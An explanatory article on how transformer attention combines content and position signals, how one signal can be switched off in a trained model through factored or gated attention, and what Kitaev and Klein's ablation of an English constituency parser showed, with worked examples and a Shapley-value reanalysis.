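# Switching off content attention or position attention in a trained transformer to see which one it relies on

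## What does it mean for attention to use content or position?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, by repeatedly mixing information between the elements. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some form of it. An operation called attention does the mixing. For each element, it computes weights over the elements of the sequence and gathers information from them in proportion to those weights. A weight can depend on an element's content (what it is), its position (where it is in the sequence), or both. To find out which one a trained model relies on, researchers can remove one from the calculation and measure how much worse the model performs.

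### How attention works

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the sentence "the dog chased the cat", each word is one token, so there are five tokens, with "the" at positions 1 and 4. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step and a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Attention is therefore the only way information can travel from one word to another. Kitaev and Klein (2018) stress this in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* when describing their parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

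Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Each token therefore has a running vector, called the residual stream, that accumulates the contributions of all earlier layers. Information present at the input, including a token's identity and position, can stay available through the last layer.

Within a layer, attention runs in several heads side by side. Vaswani and colleagues used eight. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query of $i$ and the key of $j$ (it multiplies matching entries and sums the results):

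$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This number is the attention score. The divisor keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns all the scores of one query into positive weights that sum to one, by raising the constant $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The head's output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors under these weights, so the queries and keys determine how much each token's value vector contributes.

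Suppose a head has learned to connect verbs with nouns, so that the query of "chased" scores 2 against "dog" and "cat" and 0 against the other three tokens, including itself. The softmax then gives each noun a weight of about 0.42 and each of the other tokens about 0.06. Because the two nouns get equal weights, the weights don't distinguish the animal that chased from the one that was chased.

### Why word order has to come from somewhere

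The score formula uses $i$ and $j$ only as labels. If someone shuffles the input, the same outputs come back in shuffled order, a property known as permutation equivariance. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states it as a theorem: for any matrix $P$ that reorders the rows of the input $X$,

$$\text{SelfAttention}(PX) = P \cdot \text{SelfAttention}(X)$$

Shuffling the tokens shuffles the queries and keys in the same way, which reorders the rows and columns of the score table to match. The softmax works on each row separately, so it produces the same weights in the new order, and each weight still multiplies the value of the same token.

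In the running example, this means that "chased" gets the same vector in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The two copies of "the" also have identical vectors after every layer, because they start with identical ones. Adding layers doesn't change this, and neither do the feed-forward networks, which apply the same function at every position.

This holds for an encoder, a transformer in which every token can attend to every other. Models that generate text usually have a decoder instead, with a causal mask that blocks attention to later tokens. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes the mask as a filter on the set of keys available to each query, and that filter depends on order. In a decoder, the "the" at position 1 can attend only to itself, while the "the" at position 4 can attend to four tokens, so their vectors can differ. *Position Encoding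 in Transformers* (Li, 2026) notes that the mask supplies a direction but no fine measure of distance. Still, *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which transformers with no explicit position information learned to distinguish positions.

### Three ways of supplying position

Almost all transformers also get position information from an explicit scheme. Depending on the scheme, position enters the calculation through the input, the attention score, or the queries and keys.

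**Vectors added to the input.** Vaswani and colleagues gave each position its own vector and added it to the token's vector before the first layer. The entries of the position vectors are sines and cosines of the position, with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10000 \cdot 2\pi$ positions. They chose these functions because, for any fixed $k$, the vector for position $p+k$ is a linear function of the vector for position $p$. They expected this to make it easy for a head to learn patterns such as "two words back". When the model learned a table of position vectors instead, the results were nearly identical. According to Li, GPT-2 and GPT-3 use learned tables. Such a table has a fixed length, so the model has no usable vector for positions beyond its end.

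**Biases added to the scores.** Some models add a number to each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens, and add no position vector to the token vectors. In the language model T5, each head learns these numbers during training, with separate values for short distances and shared values for ranges of longer ones. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) proposed a simpler rule, ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance. The penalty per position, or slope, is fixed for each head, and with eight heads the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. For "cat" and "dog", which are three positions apart, the steepest head subtracts 1.5 from the score and the shallowest about 0.01. The steepest head therefore strongly favours nearby words, while the shallowest hardly distinguishes near from far.

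**Rotation of queries and keys.** Rotary position encoding (RoPE) splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle per step is $\theta$, the key of "dog" at position 2 turns by $2\theta$ and the query of "chased" at position 3 by $3\theta$. A dot product depends on the angle between two vectors, so what counts is the difference, $\theta$, and it would be the same if the two words stood at positions 102 and 103. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, Li writes this as

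$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

The pairs rotate at different speeds, some suited to telling neighbouring tokens apart and others to long distances. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls RoPE the predominant method, and Li's survey of published configurations, current to August 2026, finds that open text-generating models have mostly used it since 2022.

The choice of position scheme can affect the values as well as the attention scores. When a model adds position vectors to its input, the residual stream carries position information into the values. Press and colleagues point out that score biases and rotation instead introduce position at every layer and affect only the attention weights, so the values contain no explicit position information.

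### The four parts of an attention score

Added vectors make it possible to write down exactly what "using content" and "using position" mean. If the input for token $i$ is a word vector $w_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$, then multiplying by the query matrix gives a part that comes from the word and a part that comes from the position. The same goes for the key. Write these parts as $q = q^c + q^p$ and $k = k^c + k^p$, with $c$ for content and $p$ for position. Leaving out the constant divisor, the score expands into four terms:

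$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i^c \cdot k_j^c + q_i^c \cdot k_j^p + q_i^p \cdot k_j^c + q_i^p \cdot k_j^p$$

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) calls the four terms in the attention score word-to-word, word-to-position, position-to-word and position-to-position. Each lets a head use a different combination of content and position to decide where to attend.

| Term | What a head can do with it | In "the dog chased the cat" |
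|---|---|---|
| $q^c \cdot k^c$ (content with content) | Attend to a matching or related word, wherever it is | The second "the" attends to the first; "chased" attends to both nouns |
| $q^p \cdot k^p$ (position with position) | Attend to a place, whatever the words are | Every token attends to the previous one |
| $q^c \cdot k^p$ (content with position) | Attend to a fixed place whenever the query is a certain word | Both copies of "the" attend to position 5, which happens to hold "cat" |
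| $q^p \cdot k^c$ (position with content) | Attend to a certain word from a fixed place | Position 1 attends to "chased", whatever word stands at position 1 |

Content attention is the part of the score that depends on what the tokens are, the content-with-content term. Position attention is the part that depends on where the tokens are, either the position-with-position term or a distance bias if the model has one. The cross terms are the two products that mix content and position.

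Suppose the invented head's position attention adds 2 to the score of the token immediately before the query. "Chased" now scores 4 against "dog", 2 against "cat" and 0 against the rest. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.84 for "dog", 0.11 for "cat" and 0.02 for each other token. Content attention raised the scores of both nouns, and position attention raised "dog" above "cat".

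The cross terms have less obvious uses. Kitaev and Klein give the example of "the" and the fifth position as a pattern that a network could learn but probably shouldn't, because it would fit accidents of the training sentences. Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms for a batch of sentences in a trained copy of BERT, a language encoder. The two cross terms looked almost uniform, which they took as a reason to drop them from their own design. A plot of one model on one batch is thin evidence, and they limit the claim to absolute positions (fifth word, ninth word), since other studies had found that pairing words with relative distances improves performance.

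An experiment by Gu and colleagues also gives a more direct reason for caution. They trained small six-layer decoders to report the distance between two trigger words hidden in a sequence, which requires the model to both recognise the words and locate them. RoPE, in which position multiplies content, learned fastest and generalised best out of six configurations, ahead of added vectors and both kinds of score bias. The task is synthetic and they built it to reward this kind of interaction, but it shows that a model can combine content and position to do something it couldn't do with either alone.

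The expansion is exact only in the first layer. In later layers, the vector for "chased" also includes information that earlier heads copied from neighbouring tokens, so its "content" is closer to "a verb with a dog just before it" than to the word alone. With RoPE, the expansion doesn't have a separate position term.

### Removing a signal from a trained model

Test-time ablation means removing a component from a trained model during evaluation, without further training. The experimenter deletes one kind of attention, runs the model on its usual test data and records the change in accuracy. This is easy in some architectures because they compute content and position scores with separate weights (factored attention), or average two separate sets of attention weights with a learned gate (gated positional attention).

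In the invented head, deleting position attention returns the weight on each noun to 0.42. Deleting content attention leaves "dog" with about 0.65, because it happens to be the previous word. In the six-token sentence "the dog suddenly chased the cat", the head without content attention would give about 0.60 to "suddenly" and about 0.08 to "dog". The harm an ablation does therefore depends on the test sentences as well as the head, so a useful measurement needs many sentences.

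After content attention is deleted, a head can use only position to choose where to collect information from. The value vectors still carry information about the words to the model.

Reliance is how much accuracy an already trained model loses when an experimenter removes a signal, while necessity is how much is lost when a model trains without that signal from the start. Kitaev and Klein tested both. They set content attention to zero in a trained parser, and they separately trained a parser whose queries and keys came only from position vectors. A model trained without a signal can learn another way to do the task, so the two drops in accuracy may not be close.

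An experimenter can also switch off content or position attention in only some layers. A low layer might use position to gather information from each word's neighbours, and a higher layer could then compare words by content that already includes their surroundings. Switching off one signal in every layer at once would not show that the layers differ in this way. The aim is therefore to find out both which signal directs a trained model's attention and in which layers.

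## How is one of the two signals switched off in a trained model?

The experiment needs a trained model that computes content scores and position scores separately, and a test set. The experimenter then works through six steps:

1. Find the point in each attention head where the model has computed both scores but has not yet combined them.
2. Choose the layers to alter.
3. Remove one of the two scores from every head in those layers.
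4. Run the whole test set through the altered model and record its accuracy.
5. Subtract the result from the accuracy of the unaltered model on the same test set.
6. Restore the missing score, then repeat with the other score and with other layers.

The change has to be reversible so that one removal doesn't affect the test of the next. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used hooks, which are short pieces of code that intercept a layer's output and can be detached afterwards. They removed whole layers and whole attention paths rather than a single score, but the procedure is otherwise the same. They also resampled their test questions 1,000 times to check that a drop in performance wasn't due to the particular questions they had picked.

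Their results also show that the choice of measure matters. One of their models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 6 layers of ordinary attention and 18 layers of linear attention, a substitute that takes less compute. On a four-choice knowledge test, the intact model scored 0.489. It scored 0.214 without ordinary attention and 0.250 without linear attention. Both scores are about the level of guessing, so we can't tell from them which removal did more damage. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 7.6 to 625 without ordinary attention and to 268,337 without linear attention.

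### Factored attention

In most transformers the first step is the difficult one, because word and position share a single vector. Kitaev and Klein designed their parser to keep the two apart. Their original version added three vectors for each word: $w_t$ for the word, $m_t$ for its part-of-speech tag (noun, verb and so on) and $p_t$ for its position. The factored version places the position vector next to the other two:

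$$z_t = w_t + m_t + p_t \quad \text{becomes} \quad z_t = [\,w_t + m_t \,;\, p_t\,]$$

The result has 1,024 entries, of which 512 describe the word and 512 its position.

This isn't enough to separate the scores. The head still multiplies the whole vector by a query matrix, and if that matrix is full, every entry of the query can draw on both halves. When Kitaev and Klein trained a parser with this change alone, its accuracy stayed about where it had been. They therefore also fixed part of every weight matrix at zero:

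$$W = \begin{bmatrix} W^{(c)} & 0 \\ 0 & W^{(p)} \end{bmatrix}$$

A matrix of this shape is block-diagonal. The upper block turns the word half of the input into the word half of the query, and the lower block does the same for position. The zeros stop anything from crossing over. Keys get the same treatment, and since a dot product only multiplies matching entries, the score becomes a sum of two parts:

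$$q \cdot k = q^{(c)} \cdot k^{(c)} + q^{(p)} \cdot k^{(p)}$$

The model has no weights for computing the cross terms, which rules out patterns such as "the" always attending to one fixed position, as Kitaev and Klein note in their conference poster. Because the constraint also applies to the feed-forward networks, it removes about half of the parser's parameters.

Switching off content attention in a layer means replacing $q^{(c)} \cdot k^{(c)}$ with zero in every head, and switching off position attention means doing the same to $q^{(p)} \cdot k^{(p)}$.

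The weight matrices keep the two halves strictly separate, but information can still pass between them through the attention weights. Each head computes one set of attention weights from the summed score and applies it to both halves of the value vectors. From the second layer on, the position half of a word's vector is therefore a mixture of positions weighted partly by the words' content.

The same additive structure appears in later work. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) assumes it in a theoretical model used for a proof. Each position is represented by a vector with a single 1, so the position score for tokens $i$ and $j$ is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of a learned table. Some large language models also have this structure, because each key joins an unrotated part to a part that carries RoPE (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, *Through the Bottleneck*, 2026).

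*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the removal step to one head that has such a split and helps a model predict closing brackets. The head's strongest attention fell on the matching opening bracket in 17.57% of cases with the full score, 15.27% with the unrotated part alone, and 0.041% with the rotated part alone. The head evidently finds the bracket mostly through the unrotated part. But RoPE multiplies content by position, so the rotated part also depends on content, and removing the unrotated part doesn't remove all of the content.

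### Gated positional attention

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, combined the two signals in another way. Their model classifies images, and its tokens are small square patches of the image. Each head computes one full set of attention weights from content and another from position, then takes a weighted average:

$$A_{ij} = (1 - \sigma(\lambda))\,\text{softmax}_j(Q_i \cdot K_j) + \sigma(\lambda)\,\text{softmax}_j(v \cdot r_{ij})$$

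Each head learns its own gate, the number $\lambda$. The function $\sigma$ converts $\lambda$ to a value between 0 and 1, which is the share of attention that goes to position. All gates start at $\lambda = 1$, which gives position a share of about 0.73. Because the content and position shares add up to one, the averaged weights do too.

The position score $v \cdot r_{ij}$ depends only on the offset $\delta$ from patch $i$ to patch $j$. The vector $r_{ij}$ is fixed and contains the squared length of the offset and its two coordinates, $(\lVert\delta\rVert^2, \delta_1, \delta_2)$. The vector $v$ is learned, and starts as $-\alpha(1, -2\Delta_1, -2\Delta_2)$. Multiplying these out and completing the square gives

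$$v \cdot r_{ij} = -\alpha \lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

The second term is the same for every patch. The first is largest at the offset $\Delta$ and decreases with distance from it, faster when $\alpha$ is larger. So at the start of training, each head attends mainly to one place near the query patch, such as the patch diagonally up and to the left.

D'Ascoli and colleagues switched off content attention by setting the gate $\sigma(\lambda)$ to 1 in the trained model, overriding the value the head had learned. Setting it to 0 switches off position attention. Only the first ten of the model's twelve attention layers have this gate. The last two use ordinary attention, so the procedure can't separate content attention from position attention there.

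They added the gate because summing the scores before the softmax had worked badly. Content and position scores can differ a lot in size, and the smaller one then hardly affects the weights. They trained a version with summed scores for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). It learned quickly at first, but it kept attending by position and hardly used content, and an ordinary image transformer eventually overtook it.

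*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) deals with the size problem without a gate. Its text encoder gives each token a content vector of 720 numbers and a position vector of 48. Each head projects both to the same length before taking dot products, so that the longer vector doesn't dominate the sum. The encoder also adds a learned bias for relative distance as a third term, which leaves three signals to remove instead of two.

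### The same scores, removed in two ways

In this example, one query attends to three keys, with content scores of 2, 0 and 0 and position scores of 0, 0 and 3. The first key scores highest on content and the third scores highest on position. The table shows the attention weights under each design, with the gate at 0.5.

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored, both signals on | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.705 |
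| Gated at 0.5, both signals on | 0.416 | 0.076 | 0.508 |
| Position off, either design | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Content off, either design | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.909 |

Both designs end up with the same attention weights after a signal is removed, but they start with different weights, so the removal changes them by different amounts. In the factored head, removing position shifts 0.60 of the attention weight from one key to another, while removing content shifts 0.21. In the gated head, removing either signal shifts 0.40.

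The reason is that adding scores before the softmax multiplies their effects:

$$e^{c_j + p_j} = e^{c_j} \cdot e^{p_j}$$

Each key's attention weight is a content factor times a position factor, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Setting a signal's factor to 1 for every key removes that signal. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes the first layer of GPT-2 Small this way. It finds that the position factor favours nearby tokens in some heads and declines slowly with distance in others. In a third group, the factor is about equal everywhere, so removing position attention from those heads would change almost nothing.

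A very small factor can also push a key's weight close to zero in the factored head. If the first key had a position score of −10, its weight there would be below 0.001, however well its content matched. In the gated head it would still get 0.39, half of its content weight of 0.787. Roughly, factored attention requires a key to match in both content and position, while gated attention gives it weight for matching in either.

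With a gate, removing one set of attention weights gives the other the full share. If the position share is $g$, removing position can shift at most $g$ of the attention weight, and removing content at most $1 - g$. A head with a position share of 0.02 will therefore barely change when it loses position. Factored attention has no gate, so the effect of removing a signal depends on the relative size of the content and position scores. If the third key's position score were 6 instead of 3, removing content would shift less than 0.02 of the weight, even though the content scores would be as distinct as before.

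These are changes in attention, and a large one may not reduce accuracy. If keys 1 and 3 carry similar information, the head's output hardly depends on which one it attends to. Lequeu and colleagues sort the 36 heads of their encoder by how much removing each signal changes their attention, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. This shows which signal steers a head's attention, but the model has to be run on the test set to see whether that affects accuracy.

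### What zero removes, and what it leaves

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by their total. Content scores of 102, 100 and 100 therefore give the same weights as 2, 0 and 0. Setting all the content scores to zero, or all to 50, removes the effect of content on the attention weights. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) relies on the same property when it compares the parts of an attention score by how much they vary across keys, since a part that is large but constant has no effect.

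In a gated head, zeroing the content scores has a different effect from moving the gate. With three keys, content scores of zero give each key a weight of 1/3. A gate of 0.5 would mix these equal weights with the position weights of 0.045, 0.045 and 0.909, giving a more diffuse result of 0.189, 0.189 and 0.621. Moving the gate to 1 leaves only the position weights. In a factored head, an experimenter could also use an average or a random vector instead of zero.

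With content attention switched off, the model still gets information about the words through their value vectors. If the third key is "cat", its weight is 0.909, and its value vector makes up most of the head's output. If "fish" replaces "cat", the weight stays at 0.909, but the output changes because "fish" has a different value vector. Kitaev and Klein compare attention by position alone to convolution, an operation common in image recognition that combines the inputs at fixed offsets. Convolutional networks can do a lot, so a model without content attention may still perform well.

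Switching off position attention also leaves some position information in the model. In the parser, the value vectors keep their position half. d'Ascoli and colleagues left ordinary position vectors in the input of their image model, so even its content scores can depend partly on where a patch is. Each experiment therefore measures the effect of losing one way of directing attention.

### Choosing the layers

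A model with eight layers has 255 different sets of layers from which an experimenter could remove a signal, and one with 36 layers has about 69 billion. A layer sweep tries a small, orderly selection of them. For a six-layer model, the usual choices look like this:

| Sweep | Layers that lose the signal | What a drop in accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 1, then 2, then 3, and so on | The rest of the model can't make up for the loss in that layer |
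| Cumulative from the bottom | 1, then 1–2, then 1–3, and so on | The signal in the remaining upper layers isn't enough |
| Cumulative from the top | 6, then 5–6, then 4–6, and so on | The signal in the remaining lower layers isn't enough |

The three methods can give different results for the same model. For example, layers 2 and 5 might each be able to use position to find the previous word, so that accuracy falls only when both lose it. Removing position from one layer at a time would then cause no drop. The sweep from the bottom would cause a drop on reaching layer 5, and the sweep from the top would cause one on reaching layer 2. Together, the two sweeps would show that each layer can make up for the loss of the other, which neither sweep could show alone.

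The direction of the sweep also affects how much the removal disrupts the rest of the model. A sweep from the top leaves the layers below running as usual, so the lowest altered layer receives the same input as in the intact model. When the sweep starts at the bottom, every higher layer receives vectors unlike those it received in training. Some of the damage from altering early layers may therefore have little to do with the removed signal.

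Borobia and colleagues found a stark case of this when they deleted six random layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B in each of five trials. Perplexity reached 204,370 in the one trial that included the first layer and averaged about 350 in the other four. Deleting whole layers disturbs a model far more than zeroing a score, but the result is a good reason to ask what any disturbance of the same layer would have done. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this comparison. It removes a chosen direction from a model's internal vectors, one layer at a time, and removes random directions at the same layer as a control. It concludes that in the lower half of the networks it tests, a drop reported without the control isn't interpretable. An attention experiment could similarly disturb a layer's scores by the same amount as switching off one signal does, but without singling out content or position.

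A sweep can also test individual heads instead of whole layers. Gu and colleagues removed the heads of their small RoPE models one by one. Accuracy collapsed when they removed one head in the first layer, while removing any of the others made little difference. A sweep by layer would have identified only the layer. But removing a head removes its content attention, position attention and values together, so this test alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

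The two experiments that define the method switched signals off in only a few combinations of layers. d'Ascoli and colleagues removed each signal from 3, 5 or 10 layers. They don't list the layers, but their discussion of "first" and "last" layers suggests they counted from the bottom. Kitaev and Klein removed content attention from two or four layers at either end of their eight-layer parser, but removed position attention only from all eight at once. They label their results by the layers that keep content attention, so "first 4 layers only" means it was removed from layers 5 to 8.

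## What did the ablation find in a sentence parser?

In 2018, Kitaev and Klein switched off content attention and position attention in a trained parser for English. The parser lost far more accuracy without position attention than without content attention. Switching off content attention did more harm in the upper layers than in the lower ones. The experiment consists of seven scores from one model.

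### The parser and its score

Constituency parsing divides a sentence into nested phrases and labels each one. The correct parse of "the dog chased the cat" has four labelled brackets: one for the whole sentence, one for the noun phrase "the dog", one for the verb phrase "chased the cat", and one for the noun phrase "the cat" inside that verb phrase.

The parser has two parts. An encoder of 8 layers with 8 heads each turns every word into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The other part scores possible phrases. For any run of words, it takes half of the vector of four words: the one just before the run, the first, the last and the one just after. It subtracts these in pairs and passes the result through a small network, which gives a score for each label. The score of a tree is the sum over its phrases,

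$$s(T) = \sum_{(i,j,l)\in T} s(i,j,l)$$

where $i$ and $j$ mark the ends of a phrase and $l$ is its label. A search algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total. This scoring part comes from earlier parsers, among them the one that Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018), in *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, built around an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time.

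Researchers usually compare parsers by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the parser's brackets that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct brackets that the parser finds. A bracket is correct only if both its ends and its label match the reference parse.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

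If a parser misses the noun phrase "the cat" but gets the other three brackets right, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.857, usually written as 85.7.

The sentences come from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with a correct tree for every sentence. Yang and Deng (2020), in *Strongly Incremental Constituency Parsing with Graph Neural Networks*, report that the standard split has 39,832 sentences for training, 1,700 for development and 2,416 for testing. All the ablation scores are from the 1,700 development sentences.

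### Why the parser has separate content and position scores

Kitaev and Klein first built a parser that added word, tag and position vectors together. It reached 92.67 F1 on the development set, compared with 92.24 for the LSTM parser. They then trained a version whose attention could use only position, and it scored just 0.27 lower. They found it strange that content attention helped so little, and suspected that mixing content and position information in one vector let one kind of attention dominate and kept the network from finding the best balance.

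The factored parser was their remedy. They tested its two changes, side-by-side vectors and block-diagonal weight matrices, separately and together:

| Input vectors | Weight matrices | Development F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Full | 92.67 |
| Side by side | Full | 92.60 |
| Added | Block-diagonal | 92.63 |
| Side by side | Block-diagonal | 93.15 |

Neither change helps alone. Full matrices mix the two halves again, and adding the vectors puts word and position information into both halves before they reach the block-diagonal matrices. Having about half as many parameters does not by itself explain the factored parser's improvement, because the control in the third row has the same sparse matrices and gains nothing.

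The improvement of 0.48 is slightly larger than the 0.43 gained by replacing the LSTM with attention, but each figure comes from a single reported score. Yang and Deng later tested the same idea in a different component, a graph network that processes partly built trees, and trained each version five times. Separating content from position raised the average F1 from 96.25 to 96.34 in English, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.03, and from 93.49 to 93.59 in Chinese, with standard errors of about 0.27. They report this as an improvement in all settings, but gains this small could be due to chance. The encoder separated content from position in both versions, so the experiment doesn't retest the original 0.48.

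The 64-number queries and keys are also split equally between content and position, so a larger loss when position attention is switched off can't be due to position having more of the parser's capacity.

### The seven scores

Kitaev and Klein ran the ablation on the factored parser that scored 93.15. The rows below give the layers that lose each signal, and the last column gives the drop from the intact parser:

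| Content attention off in | Position attention off in | F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | No layers | 93.15 | – |
| No layers | All 8 layers | 72.45 | 20.70 |
| All 8 layers | No layers | 90.84 | 2.31 |
| Layers 5–8 | No layers | 91.77 | 1.38 |
| Layers 1–4 | No layers | 92.82 | 0.33 |
| Layers 7–8 | No layers | 92.42 | 0.73 |
| Layers 1–2 | No layers | 92.90 | 0.25 |

The intact parser falls 6.85 points short of a perfect score. The shortfall grows by about a third, to 9.16 points, when content attention is switched off, and to four times its original size, 27.55 points, when position attention is switched off.

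Kitaev and Klein draw two conclusions: position attention contributes most to the parser, and content attention is more useful in the later layers.

### Position attention contributes more than content attention

Losing position attention is so damaging partly because of the parser's design. Without it, the word halves of the two "the" vectors in "the dog chased the cat" stay nearly identical through all eight layers, much as in an encoder with no position information. Attention can't supply the information that one "the" comes before "dog" and the other before "cat". This is a serious handicap for a parser because a phrase is a run of neighbouring words.

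The parser probably still scores 72.45 partly because the phrase scorer takes the words on either side of each boundary directly from the encoder's output. Each of those vectors still includes the word's own identity and position, whatever happened in the attention layers. Some brackets are also easy, such as the one around the entire sentence. The 72.45 therefore doesn't measure what content attention achieves. To measure that, we'd also need the parser's score with both signals off, when every word attends equally to all words and each head returns a plain average, but the table doesn't include it.

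The ranking of the two signals doesn't depend on this missing score. One way to see this is to use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average gain. With two signals there are only two orders. Let $x$ be the F1 with both off. Adding position first raises the score from $x$ to 90.84, and adding it second raises it from 72.45 to 93.15. Content gets the corresponding treatment:

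$$\phi_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(90.84 - x) + (93.15 - 72.45)\big]$$

$$\phi_{\text{content}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(72.45 - x) + (93.15 - 90.84)\big]$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels $x$ and leaves

$$\phi_{\text{position}} - \phi_{\text{content}} = 90.84 - 72.45 = 18.39$$

Position is ahead by 18.39 points whatever the missing score would be. How much of the total credit goes to content, on the other hand, depends heavily on it. The values of $x$ below are invented:

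| F1 with both signals off | Credit to position | Credit to content | Content's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35.77 | 17.38 | 33% |
| 60 | 25.77 | 7.38 | 22% |
| 70 | 20.77 | 2.38 | 10% |

The ratio of 20.70 to 2.31 therefore doesn't show that position is nine times as important. The Shapley calculation also adds no evidence for the ranking, because with two contributors the difference in credit always equals the difference between the scores each gets on its own.

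The missing score would also show whether the two signals can substitute for each other. Their separate drops add up to 23.01. If the parser scored below 70.14 with both off, it would lose more than that sum, meaning each signal had been making up for some of the other's absence. A score above 70.14 would suggest that the signals work only in combination. The signals probably overlap somewhat. Kitaev and Klein noticed heads that almost always attend to the start token, a marker placed before the first word. It has its own word vector and its own fixed position, so a head could find it by either signal.

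### Content attention matters more in the upper layers

In the table, removing content attention does more damage in the upper layers than in the same number of lower layers. Removing it from the upper four lowers the parser's score by 1.38 points, compared with 0.33 for the lower four. For the top two and bottom two, the drops are 0.73 and 0.25. This result is more convincing because removing content attention from lower layers also disturbs all the layers above, yet it does less damage.

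The drops for the two halves don't add up, however. Together they come to 1.71, but removing content attention from all eight layers costs 2.31. The extra 0.60 suggests that the halves partly stand in for each other, so that the full cost appears only when both lose content attention. The cost of losing it in one half depends on the state of the other:

| Half that loses content attention | Cost if the other half still has it | Cost if the other half has lost it | Average |
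|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–4 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Layers 5–8 | 1.38 | 1.98 | 1.68 |

The averages are again Shapley values, this time with no missing score, and they add up to 2.31. The upper half's value is 1.05 higher in every column. But 0.33 understates how much the lower layers use content, since removing content attention there has almost three times the effect once the upper layers can't compensate.

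How sharply content attention is concentrated in the late layers depends on the direction of the sweep:

| Sweep | Layers added at this step | Extra drop | Extra drop per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the top | 7–8 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| From the top | 5–6 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| From the top | 1–4 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| From the bottom | 1–2 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| From the bottom | 3–4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| From the bottom | 5–8 | 1.98 | 0.50 |

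When content attention is switched off from the bottom layer up, it seems almost irrelevant until layer 5 and then suddenly important. When it is switched off from the top layer down, its contribution declines gradually. Both sweeps indicate that the upper half relies on it more, but only the bottom-up sweep suggests a sharp change halfway up. Kitaev and Klein describe content attention as especially helpful at the final layers, but in the top-down sweep layers 5–6 have nearly as large an effect as layers 7–8, and they didn't test layers 5–6 alone.

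### Position attention by layer is untested

The table can't show whether position attention matters more in early layers, because Kitaev and Klein removed it only from all eight layers at once. Removing it from layers 1–4 might lower the score by 5 points, and removing it from layers 5–8 might lower it by 12. Position attention would then matter more in the later layers, as content attention does, and every published score could still be the same.

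Their own interpretation is more cautious, but it still goes beyond the scores. They find the results consistent with the lower layers acting like a dilated convolutional network, one with gaps between its offsets, while the upper layers balance the two kinds of attention more evenly. Removing content attention from the lower layers lowers the score only slightly, which is consistent with their interpretation but equally consistent with neither kind of attention doing much in those layers. Comparing the balance at different depths requires the drop in score from removing each kind of attention at each depth, and half of those numbers are missing.

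The missing runs would have taken little time. A closely related version of the parser took 18 hours to train on a single graphics processor but 8 seconds to parse the development set. At that speed, it would take about half a minute to do four runs that remove position attention from the bottom half of the encoder, the top half, the bottom two layers and the top two layers. Testing all 255 possible sets of layers for one signal would take 34 minutes.

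### How much the small differences can bear

Kitaev and Klein report one score per row, from one trained parser, with no error bars. Gaddy and colleagues, by contrast, averaged the development score of their LSTM parser over ten trials. The lack of repeated trials hardly matters for the 20.70 points lost without position attention, but it matters more for some of the other differences, which are much smaller.

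Yang and Deng's five-run experiments give a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. Their standard errors for English were 0.03 and 0.06, which means individual runs vary around the average by about 0.07 to 0.13 points. Two separately trained parsers of that kind would then often differ by 0.1 or 0.2 points without any change in design. The comparison is only approximate because these parsers were stronger, started from a large pretrained language model, and were scored on the test set.

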